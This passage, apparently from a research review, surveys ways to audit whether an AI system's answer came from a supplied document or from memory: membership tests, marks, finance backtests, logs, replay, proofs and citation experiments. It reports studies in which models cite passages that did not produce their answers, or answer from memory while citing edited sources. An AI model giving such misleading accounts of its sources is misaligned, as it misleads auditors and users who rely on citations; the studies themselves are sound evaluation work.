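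All these researchers could count false positives because they knew what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) that nobody outside the developer can count them for a commercial model. The false-positive rate is the chance of a positive result when the model has not trained on the text, so measuring it would mean retraining the model without that text. Instead, testers often use articles published after the training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model can have a higher loss on them than on older articles even if it trained on neither.

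The error can be larger than the effect the tester is looking for. When Banaei and colleagues added physics and other research papers from one online archive to a model's training data, the model also became better at predicting papers from that archive that it had never seen. This improvement was nearly twice the additional improvement from training on a particular paper.

### Knowing the content of an unseen document

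Even a perfect membership test would not rule out memory, because a model can know what a document contains without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from the training data. The model would still learn the names and plots from encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites. Similarly, a model that never saw the national guideline could learn the 10 mg dose from a textbook or another hospital's website.

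*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) makes the same point about natural language in general: an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, and a paraphrase in the training data can preserve a text's information without matching its words, so tests are prone to confuse such texts. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag close neighbours of training examples as training data, and described how a company could use this in court to discredit an auditor. The mistake does less harm in an audit of reliance, because a model trained on a near copy may well have learned the content.

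A patient's record is less likely than a guideline to be on the web, but much of its content may be predictable. An insurer's tool can give the usual 14 days of rehabilitation as its answer even if the physiotherapist's note was not in its training data and the tool did not use the note when answering.

Finding a document in the training data also does not show that an answer came from memory. The model may not have retained the content, and a model that has memorized an answer can still take it from the supplied document, as the altered-passage tests by Abbas and colleagues suggested.

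### Testing what is in a retrieval store

Membership inference can also test whether a document is in the collection that a RAG system searches. *DCMI* (2025) defines the task as returning 1 if the document is in the collection and 0 if it isn't. In the hardest version, the tester sees only the system's answers. A regulator could usually demand a list of the files instead, but a publisher that suspects an AI legal assistant of using its commentary may have only the assistant's answers as evidence.

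*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. The tester turns the document into a query, scores how closely the system's response matches the document, and compares the score with a threshold. *E-MIA* (2026) uses exam-style questions in four formats about specific facts in the document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents a version that needs only a handful of questions. If the document is public, the model might answer correctly from memory, so the tester has to rule out memory here too.

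Marking the document avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues proposed marks for training data, such as a random nine-digit number that a news publisher adds to each article. The tester later compares the probability the model assigns to the real number with those it assigns to other numbers the publisher could have drawn. If the real number ranks among the top *k* of *N* numbers that were equally likely to be drawn, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. This bound holds without retraining, as long as the number is random and has not influenced other texts in the training data.

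The same reasoning applies to a retrieval store, where a system can quote the number. Suppose a hospital adds a random nine-digit reference number to its private copy of the guideline and asks the assistant for that number. The chance of guessing it is one in a billion, so a correct answer shows that the system had access to that copy.

A mark can also be in the wording. One method is to divide the vocabulary at random into two lists and write text that slightly favours one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 28 favoured tokens where ordinary writing would contain about nine, a count that would almost never occur by chance. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. An assistant that paraphrases a marked page might also reproduce some of the preference, but an answer as short as "10 mg" has too few words to show it.

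A mark in an output proves that the system had access to the marked copy and used at least the mark, but not that any other part of the answer came from that copy. For example, the assistant could recall the dose from memory and copy only the reference number from the guideline into the citation.

### Look-ahead bias in finance

Researchers in finance have studied the effect of memory in most detail, because they often test forecasting methods on past events. In such a backtest, a model reads an old document and predicts what happened next, and the researcher compares the prediction with the known outcome. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) defines look-ahead bias as the use of information that would not have been available when the prediction was supposedly made. For example, *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) points out that a model assessing Boeing's risks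 from its 2018 filings might draw on the later 737 MAX scandal. The assessment would still appear to rest on the filings.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, devised a direct test of recall. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is

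*P*(up) + *P*(down),

the probability that the model commits to a direction. On 29 July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

Average recall was well above zero for dates up to the end of 2023, when the model's training data ended, and then fell almost to zero. Gao and colleagues also found that when the model read a headline as one step more favourable, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. This link was about a third stronger for each standard deviation of extra recall. In 2024, recall no longer made a detectable difference. This is good evidence that memory improved the forecasts as a group, but it can't show whether memory produced any particular forecast.

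Telling a model to ignore events after a given date does not reliably stop it from using its memory of them. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o to forecast whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore anything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training data, but 40% for quarters after the training data ended.

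They also prove that, when a model has seen the outcomes, its answers alone cannot show whether it used forecasting skill or memory, because either could produce the same answers. A model that fails a recall test may still remember the outcomes, since another prompt might bring the memory out. They consider simple extraction mostly safe, because later events don't change the correct answer. Look-ahead bias is therefore less of a risk when a bank's assistant copies an income figure from an old payslip than when it assesses the prospects of the borrower's employer.

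Membership scores have not helped to identify remembered forecasts. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores could be used to identify which of seven models had a given date in their training data. The AUROC was as high as 0.99, but mostly because some models produce higher scores than others on any text. After the researchers corrected for that, it fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. The paper's first version reported a large gain in trading performance from filtering out suspect forecasts. The researchers withdrew that claim after finding, among other errors, that they had deducted trading costs from the rival strategies but not from their own.

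Recall tests need a better baseline than chance. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above 2%. Models that could not have known most of the outcomes still reached an AUROC of up to 0.64, apparently because they associated certain dates and eras with strong growth. Six of seven modern models beat a comparison model that could not know the outcomes, so they probably remembered some of them. Forecasts that used these models' readings of Federal Reserve documents showed no clear improvement. However, the forecast comparison could reliably detect only differences in error of about 9% or more, and the estimated differences were a few percent.

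### Models whose training stops at a date

One way to rule out memory is to test a model only on events after its training ended. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by asking for economic figures before their official release. But a new model has few such events to test on. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes a trap in which long backtests are misleading and the period after training is too short for reliable statistics.

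Researchers can avoid this problem by training models only on text up to a chosen date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a program collected them, since the collected copy can't contain anything written later.

To measure look-ahead bias, they had the models rate about 61,000 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When each headline was rated by a model whose training had stopped the year before, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, whose training covered the outcomes, the figure was 0.330. The part of the 2024 model's rating that differed from the earlier models' ratings also predicted returns. Memory seems to have helped, although most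 of the predictive power remained without it. According to Roy and colleagues, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concluded that the bias was modest, and its date-limited models did about as well as a much larger ordinary model.

A date-limited model is the cleanest way to exclude memory if its training texts are dated correctly. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests its models by asking them who won elections held after their cutoff dates, but acknowledges that wrongly dated texts could expose the models to later information.

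The larger difficulty for an auditor is that banks do not use these date-limited models. *DatedGPT* has far fewer parameters than a leading commercial model, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached only 4 billion. If a date-limited model is given a borrower's file and reaches the same conclusion as the bank's assistant, the file contained enough to support that conclusion, but the assistant may still have reached it some other way.

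### Hiding names and numbers

Another approach is to keep the model and disguise the documents. Researchers replace company names, dates and sometimes figures with placeholders, so that the model can't connect the text with what it memorized in training. Medical researchers have hidden gene names for the same reason.

Models can often identify anonymized documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a furniture company, with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

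Masking can also remove information the model should use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This may be bad news about a failing retailer but good news about a profitable technology company, and with the name and number hidden the two announcements look the same. In one test, GPT-4o-mini predicted credit-rating downgrades from earnings calls held after its training data ended, so it was unlikely to remember the outcomes. It still did better with the original transcripts than with masked ones. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model relied on memory just because it does worse after masking.

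### A value the model could not have guessed

The argument by elimination is strongest when the answer contains an unguessable value from a document written after training ended. Suppose a borrower's bank statement from last week shows a balance of $4,317.62, and the answer from the bank's assistant contains exactly that figure. The model can't have learned the balance in training, and the chance of guessing it to the cent is negligible. If the assistant could have found the figure only in the statement, it came from there. The auditor can establish this without seeing the model's probabilities or rerunning anything.

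A developer's stated training cutoff can be too late or too early. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found that its Federal Reserve documents stopped in November 2022, about a year before the stated cutoff. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include material from after the official date. Checking that the document is newer than the exact model version in use is safer than relying on the stated cutoff, because a model can't have memorized a text written after its weights were fixed. This check fails if the provider updates the model without changing its name.

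The auditor also has to consider other ways the figure could have reached the model, such as a web search, the user's question or another page in the file. Any of these would rule out memory, but the figure might not have come from the page the assistant cited.

Few values in medicine or law are as distinctive as a bank balance. If a guideline's dose changes from 10 mg to 15 mg after the model's release, an answer of 15 mg is good evidence that the model used the new edition, though it could be a guess. The auditor can estimate how often the model guesses 15 mg by asking the question many times without the guideline. If the model answers 15 mg in 2% of those runs, that answer is at most 50 times as likely when the model used the new edition as when it didn't. A new edition also usually repeats much of the old one. If the dose for patients with poor kidney function is still 5 mg, the new publication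 date doesn't rule out that the model remembered it.

The proof also covers only the value. The assistant may have copied the borrower's balance from her statement and still recommended refusal because of her occupation, so an accurate balance in its summary would not show that the bank complied with Regulation B.

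## The view that the process should be recorded and constrained

Checking citations, measuring influence and ruling out memory are all attempts to work out afterwards where an answer came from. A different view is that the organisation using the system should make this easier from the start. It should record what went into each answer, limit what the model can write, and name a person who takes responsibility for the result.

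One argument for recording the process is that AI systems keep changing. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later, because providers update models and organisations change the documents and instructions around them. Without a record made when the answer was produced, an auditor can only test the current system. Constraining the process can also stop a bad answer before anyone acts on it, whereas an audit usually comes later.

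### What to record

An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls a record of only the question and the answer a transcript rather than an audit trail. Many organisations keep only this record and assume it is enough. In the article's example, an assistant answers an employee's question about executive pay using data the employee had no right to see. The transcript contains the question and the reply, but not which files the system retrieved or whether an access check ran.

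To audit reliance on documents, an organisation would need to keep at least the following:

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, who asked it and when | To identify the case and the rules that applied that day |
| Each document's identifier, version and dates in force | To check that the guideline or statute was current |
| A hash of each document | To detect later changes to the file |
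| The exact text the model received, including instructions | To see which passages reached the model |
| The model version and settings | To run the question again |
| The full output, including failed attempts | To see what the model wrote before anyone edited it |
| What the reviewer opened, changed and approved | To see what the human check consisted of |

A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a hash can show that something changed, but not what changed unless someone has kept the content. A hospital that replaces a guideline therefore has to keep the old edition as well as its hash.

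The exact text matters because a search program usually passes on extracts rather than whole documents. The hospital's log might list the right guideline even though the model received only the passage with the standard dose and not the next one about poor kidney function.

Logs can also be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs recorded that the temperature for Anthropic's models was zero, the setting that makes output least random, but the program had sent no temperature, so the provider's default applied. When the program could not find a decision in a model's output, it filled in a standard one, and the logs did not show which decisions it had filled in.

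Records are much easier to audit when they are well organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 run records from a system that develops trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find specific evidence within a fixed number of lookups. When the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked to each other, it found all the evidence and could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43.2% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions. A patient human might have done better with the disorganised files, but a regulator with thousands of cases can also make only a limited number of lookups.

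### Replaying an answer

Replay means generating a recorded answer again from its stored inputs, model version and settings. Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways to do it. In a live rerun, the system searches again, so a hospital assistant might find this year's guideline and recommend a different dose for a good reason. In a controlled replay, the auditor supplies the saved text, so any difference comes from the model or its settings.

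The same answer can come from different evidence. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance and data-processing cases. In most of the runs, an AI agent could look things up before deciding. On the data-processing task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials for 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, it quarantined the record all three times but called in a human only once.

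A single successful replay is weak evidence that a system is stable. If a system gives one answer on 90% of runs and another on 10%, with each run independent, three runs will all agree 73% of the time and eight runs 43% of the time.

Answers to simple questions about a fixed text are more repeatable. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, ran each question 50 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared in 93% to 99% of runs when answers were matched by exact wording, and in 97% to 99.8% when they were matched by meaning, depending on the model and the set of questions.

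Silent model updates are harder to deal with. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law about who may crew a spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong, and it failed each of the seven in all ten repeat runs. In April, with the same model name and prompt, it got one wrong. Chance can't plausibly explain that, so something probably changed on the provider's side. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two tests, so its results can't be replicated.

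An organisation can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model itself and keeping a copy of the weights. If it rents a model, it depends on the provider to keep old versions available. Replay also fails if someone deletes the inputs, and the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is only six months. Keeping full inputs for longer increases the privacy risk, because they contain medical and financial details.

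### What a log proves

A complete log proves that the document was available to the model, but not that the model used it. In the drug-dose example, the assistant that read the 10 mg dose and the one that recalled it would leave identical logs. Replay doesn't distinguish between them either, because a model that recalled the dose the first time will probably recall it again. Replay is useful because it gives an auditor the original conditions, which the auditor can then alter.

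Logs are much better evidence that a model did not rely on a document than that it did. If the physiotherapist's note never reached an insurer's tool, the tool can't have based its determination on that note, even if the approval letter cites it. This is probably the most useful thing an inspector could learn from a log under California's rule, and the inspector wouldn't need access to the model.

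### Copying text instead of writing it

Since a log can't show what the model did with a document, some designers restrict what the model can do. The strictest approach stops it from writing the answer at all. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds relevant passages in research papers, marks the words that answer the question, and returns only those words. The model therefore can't insert a dose it remembers from training.

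The drawback is that the system may select the wrong words. Recski and colleagues tested several extractors on 100 pairs of questions and passages, in which researchers had marked the relevant text. The best extractor, a small model trained for the task, scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing and surplus words. The best general language model scored 48.7. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the right words is partly subjective, so a perfect score was not realistic.

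Copying also doesn't prevent the misreading in the dose example. A system could quote the 5 mg dose for poor kidney function, word for word, to a doctor whose patient has healthy kidneys. If the extractor is a language model, its memory could influence which passage it selects, so quotation guarantees where the words came from but not why the system chose them. Quotation also can't produce a figure that isn't in the file, such as a borrower's debt payments as a share of her income.

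A looser design lets the model write its own answer, but only from extracts selected in an earlier step. *VeriCite* (2025) tested a version of this with Llama3-8B. The full system drafted an answer from the retrieved passages, separately selected supporting evidence, and then combined the two. When the researchers removed the draft and built the answer only from the selected evidence, correctness fell substantially. One likely reason is that the selection step missed things the draft had included. This design also gives a weaker guarantee than quotation, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

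### Labelled evidence for money-laundering alerts

Banks' monitoring software produces many alerts about possible money laundering, and staff have to decide quickly which to dismiss, watch or escalate. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built an assistant for this that receives bank policy, customer details, the reason for the alert, transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier and a date. The model must cite identifiers for its factual claims and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. A program rejects answers that cite items the model wasn't given or state amounts that don't match the evidence, then prompts the model to try again.

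The full system also alters or removes key evidence and checks that the recommendation and reasons change sensibly. The table compares it with two simpler versions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Cited items exist | Cited items contain the stated facts | Answer responds when a key item is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieved evidence | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Model with labelled evidence | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
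| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Labelling the evidence nearly eliminated invented citations, but answers often didn't change as they should have when the researchers removed an item cited as important. Some of those citations may not have influenced the answer. In other cases, the remaining evidence may have justified the same recommendation, so the score of 0.57 doesn't mean the other 43% of cases were unfaithful.

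The counterfactual checks raised the last score to 0.76, which is encouraging but not surprising, since they select for much the same behaviour that the score measures. The experiments also used synthetic alerts and transactions, so they don't show how well the checks would work on real customer files, which are messier.

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a stricter check for official decisions in general. A language model drafts an argument as a set of linked claims. A fixed program then admits the argument to the record only if each claim either links to approved evidence or is labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. The program also requires the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

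Moghaddam argues that unsupported claims cannot enter the record under these rules. That is too strong, because the rules as described require only a link to evidence, not proof that the evidence supports the claim. A model could recall the old 20 mg dose, link it to the current guideline and still satisfy the rules. The paper gives a design and worked examples but no measured results.

### Turning rules into code

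For decisions that follow definite rules, an organisation can take the language model out of the decision. Simpson and colleagues use a language model to translate a statute or policy into code, with a citation for each rule. A conventional program then applies the code to the facts of each case. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops the system.

Their spacecraft law shows the kind of rule they have in mind. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. Write *A* for meeting the basic requirement, *B* for being 60 or over, *C* for an orbital mission and *D* for having 1,000 hours. A person satisfies the rule if

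*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*.

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence qualifies through *D*. In the March test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this case wrong in all three runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in two of three, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. The program can't make this mistake if the formula is correct, and it will give the same result next year.

The program matched the expected answer in all 225 of the study's main test cases. Those answers came from the same formal rules the program uses, so the result shows that it applies the rules consistently but not that the rules represent the law accurately.

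An outside set of 949 legal questions is a better test. A language model read the facts of each case, and the program then applied the rules. The combination was right 94.8% of the time and did better overall than each of three models working alone. But on the six of the nine tasks that the researchers had chosen at random, its lead over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance.

With this design, an auditor can determine exactly whether the last step relied on a fact by changing that fact, running the program again and seeing whether the decision changes. A lender could list the conditions an applicant failed, which is close to what Regulation B means by the factors actually considered.

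But a model's memory can still affect the answer at an earlier step. The model that writes the code could reproduce a repealed version of a statute from memory and cite the current clause. If that model gives no valid citation, the Aethis system looks for the most similar passage in the source and adds it as a citation after the code is written. The model that reads the file could also record an income of $6,000 as $600.

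These errors are easier to catch than errors in free text, because a lawyer can check a rule once before the program applies it to thousands of people. Experts can also write test cases that every new version must pass. However, someone must encode the rules and redo that work after each amendment. Some rules cannot be encoded at all because they depend on judgement. For example, a program can apply the test of whether care is "medically necessary" only after someone has decided that it is or is not.

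### Extracts that reproduce the answer

Lin and colleagues propose a test that works with any model and needs only its text output. An extract counts as "verifiable provenance" for an answer if the same model, given the same question and only that extract, gives an answer with the same meaning as its answer from the full text. The extract is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

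One of their uses is in journalism, where reporters working through more than 3,500 police files needed to find which officers had used force. Checking a name by hand could mean reading a 35-page document. Lin and colleagues' program, BLIP, divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance. It typically adds blocks until the model gives the original answer again, then deletes sentences as long as the answer stays the same. On the five main sets of questions, the final extracts averaged about 3% to 11% of the text. Finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

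The simpler approach is to ask the model which sentences it used, but those sentences alone often fail to reproduce the answer. Lin and colleagues write that this happens roughly half the time, though their average failure rates are somewhat lower, at 26% for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are now old. A failure doesn't prove that the listed sentences were irrelevant, since the model may have needed one more sentence for context.

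Passing the test is limited evidence because an extract can reproduce the answer by coincidence. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper came out, for which one extract that reproduced the answer was a reference-list entry for a different paper that contained the same year. They also point out that if a question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone could reproduce the answer.

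The model's memory creates a more serious problem. If the hospital's model has memorized the 10 mg dose, it may answer "10 mg" when given only a sentence about storing the tablets, and that sentence would count as verifiable provenance. A program that keeps deleting sentences as long as the answer stays the same should eventually delete this one and return nothing, which would alert the auditor, but a program that always returns at least one sentence would hide the problem.

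An auditor therefore needs a control run with no document. If the model answers differently without a document and returns to its original answer when given the extract, the extract supplied something the model did not produce from memory alone. If the model gives the same answer both times, the auditor cannot tell from the test where the answer came from.

A model instructed to answer only from the supplied text may decline to answer when given no text, but answer from memory when given some. A second control with an unrelated page would detect this. These controls matter more for drug doses or questions based on Wikipedia, which supplied some of the study's test material, than for unpublished police files, which the model is unlikely to have seen.

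The extracts helped people check answers. In one study, eight participants rated BLIP's extracts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. The extracts are therefore worth showing to a reviewer, even when they don't establish where the answer came from.

### Proving which model ran

Logs and replays require trust in whoever runs the system. A bank could alter a log, and a provider could use a cheaper model than the one the bank paid for. A zero-knowledge proof can address this. It is cryptographic data showing that a provider carried out a specified computation correctly, without revealing private details such as the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that if the specification fixes the model, the input and the computation, a valid proof certifies that the model produced the output from that input. Checking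 the proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) cites one method that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. For another method and a 13-billion-parameter model, it estimates 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for a preparatory step. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extends the approach to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It keeps the proof's size and the time to check it constant, which makes checking easier but doesn't remove the work of generating the proof.

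*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation than a full zero-knowledge proof. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zero-knowledge proof. The new method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. It also covers only part of the computation, so it should give less assurance.

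Attested hardware is another way to do this. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. If that software also signs the input and output, an auditor can tie an answer to a particular model and text. This takes less computation than a mathematical proof, but the auditor must trust the chip's maker and the chip's security.

Neither technique shows which part of the input mattered. A language model processes every token it receives, including those in a page that has no effect on the answer. A proof that the guideline went into the computation is therefore much more secure than a log entry, but it still shows only that the guideline was available. Such a proof would be more useful for showing that a provider used the same model in two runs, one with the original document and one with an altered copy.

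### The professional who signs

An older way to assign responsibility is to require a doctor, lawyer or loan officer to sign the result. Professionals have duties that software doesn't, and a court or licensing body can punish them. They may also know things about the patient or client that aren't in the file. If a physician reads the patient's record, forms her own view and would have rejected a wrong suggestion, her decision is based on the record, regardless of what the assistant relied on.

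This is the strongest argument for not investigating the model at all, but it depends on the physician reading the record. There is little direct evidence on how often professionals read such records when they sign AI-assisted decisions. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system. Few studies measure whether human oversight works.

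Studies in other settings together suggest that a citation may increase trust even when nobody reads the source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbot users, reviews earlier studies in which people often did not check sources given as links. A separate experiment found that adding sources made people more confident in their answers. Other studies found that people engaged more with evidence when they could see it beside the claim, which is a reason to show a quotation rather than only a link.

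Experts don't always check either. In a survey reported by *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check a paper's references, and 13 of 75 authors who used AI said they had cited papers the AI suggested without reading them. The samples are small. Lawyers who sign court filings face penalties that peer reviewers don't, but some have still cited invented cases.

Flagging possible errors for reviewers may help, but reviewers can start deferring to the flags. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. A program flagged possible errors in the notes, and two people then judged separate samples of the flags. One accepted all 16 in their sample, and the other accepted 29 of 30. Nearly all the flags may have been right, but the study can't rule out that clinicians asked to check flags tend to accept them.

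One way to tell is to include some flags known to be false and count how many the reviewer rejects. An organisation could do the same with its assistant's answers by occasionally giving a reviewer one that the cited page contradicts, and correcting it before anyone acts on it. It could also log which pages each reviewer opens and for how long. The logs can't prove that anyone read a page carefully, but they can show that a decision was signed without anyone opening the patient's record.

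## Does a supporting citation show that the document produced the claim?

When a cited page supports a claim, readers assume that the claim came from that page. Experiments suggest that they are usually right, but that the citation adds almost nothing to the evidence that the page produced the claim. Researchers have tested this by copying a model's words into other documents to see whether the citation moves, and by changing a fact in the documents to see whether the answer changes.

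### Planting the model's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model had answered and cited its sources, they added a phrase it had cited, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different document and asked the question again. For example, adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a document provides no evidence about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore the addition.

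| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the answers that repeated the old phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common, and their abstract puts it at up to 57% of citations. The 57% is a share of only those cases in which the researchers had copied the model's own words into a page the model already treated as relevant. Pages in a real collection seldom contain the model's own words, so the experiment doesn't show that more than half of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful, although the abstract's wording suggests it.

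A citation that moves to another document also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In the Heath Ledger example, the passage about Ledger was still among the documents after part of the answer was added to the cartoon summary. The model could have read his name in that passage both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. The test is good evidence that the model cites documents whose words match its answer, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

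Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and also measured how often the model cites the same document without the planted words, a comparison the original study lacked. For relevant documents that the model had not originally cited, this rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer. With the words planted, the model cited these documents for the claim in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. The model, the choice of phrase and the method of counting all differed from the original study, so it is unclear which explains the fall from 57% to 14.0%.

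Comparing results with and without the planted words matters most for documents that the model already cites for something else. When Khan and Bhuyan counted any citation of such a document, the rate on Natural Questions was 84% with the planted words. It was 100% without them, because they had picked documents that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question set. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the planted phrase itself, but they made no such comparison, so it is hard to know how much of their 55% the planting caused.

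All these results can be read more charitably, because the planted words are in the document and a model told to answer from the passages may simply be following instructions when it cites them. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original, though the study could only detect differences of about seven percentage points or more. This is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward.

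### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested the answer itself by changing the evidence for it. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a question and supply five retrieved passages.
2. Find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the number is also in the question.
3. Replace the number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
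4. Ask again. If the model gives the false number, it followed the passages. If it repeats the original, it answered from memory. If it gives neither, the case is undecided.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the passages had been edited to give 1952. The 1977 date evidently came from the model's training data.

The researchers ran 800 factual questions through six open models. The last two columns of the table show the share of claims with a citation in the second run.

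| Model | Decided claims | From memory | Rate | Recalled claims with a citation | Claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

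Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rises with size, presumably because larger models store more information from training. Other factors matter too, since Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice as large.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
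| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to answer from memory when the date in the supplied document is implausible. Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included worked examples, in 12.6% of cases with four examples compared with 5.4% with none. Supplying ten passages instead of one made no clear difference.

An early version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave 2029 in its text, a model could still take 2016 from the title, and the method would count that as memory. Correcting this cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers found the error because human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, and unedited titles explained 15 of those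 disagreements. Anyone testing a hospital's assistant this way would also have to look for the old dose in file names, tables and summaries.

### How little a citation adds

In the four larger models, claims recalled from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, 35 of the 426 decided claims (8.2%) came from memory, and all 35 were among the 408 claims with a citation (8.6%). An auditor who assumes that a cited claim followed the documents will be right about nine times in ten, but would be right about as often by assuming the same of every claim, cited or not.

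In this experiment, checking whether the cited passage supports the claim did little to identify recalled claims, even though the edit had removed the recalled value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 recalled claims cited a passage that contained the claimed value, whereas 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages did. An entailment checker that read the cited passages had an AUROC of only 0.532, close to guessing. Three other checkers, applied to all the retrieved passages, were no more useful.

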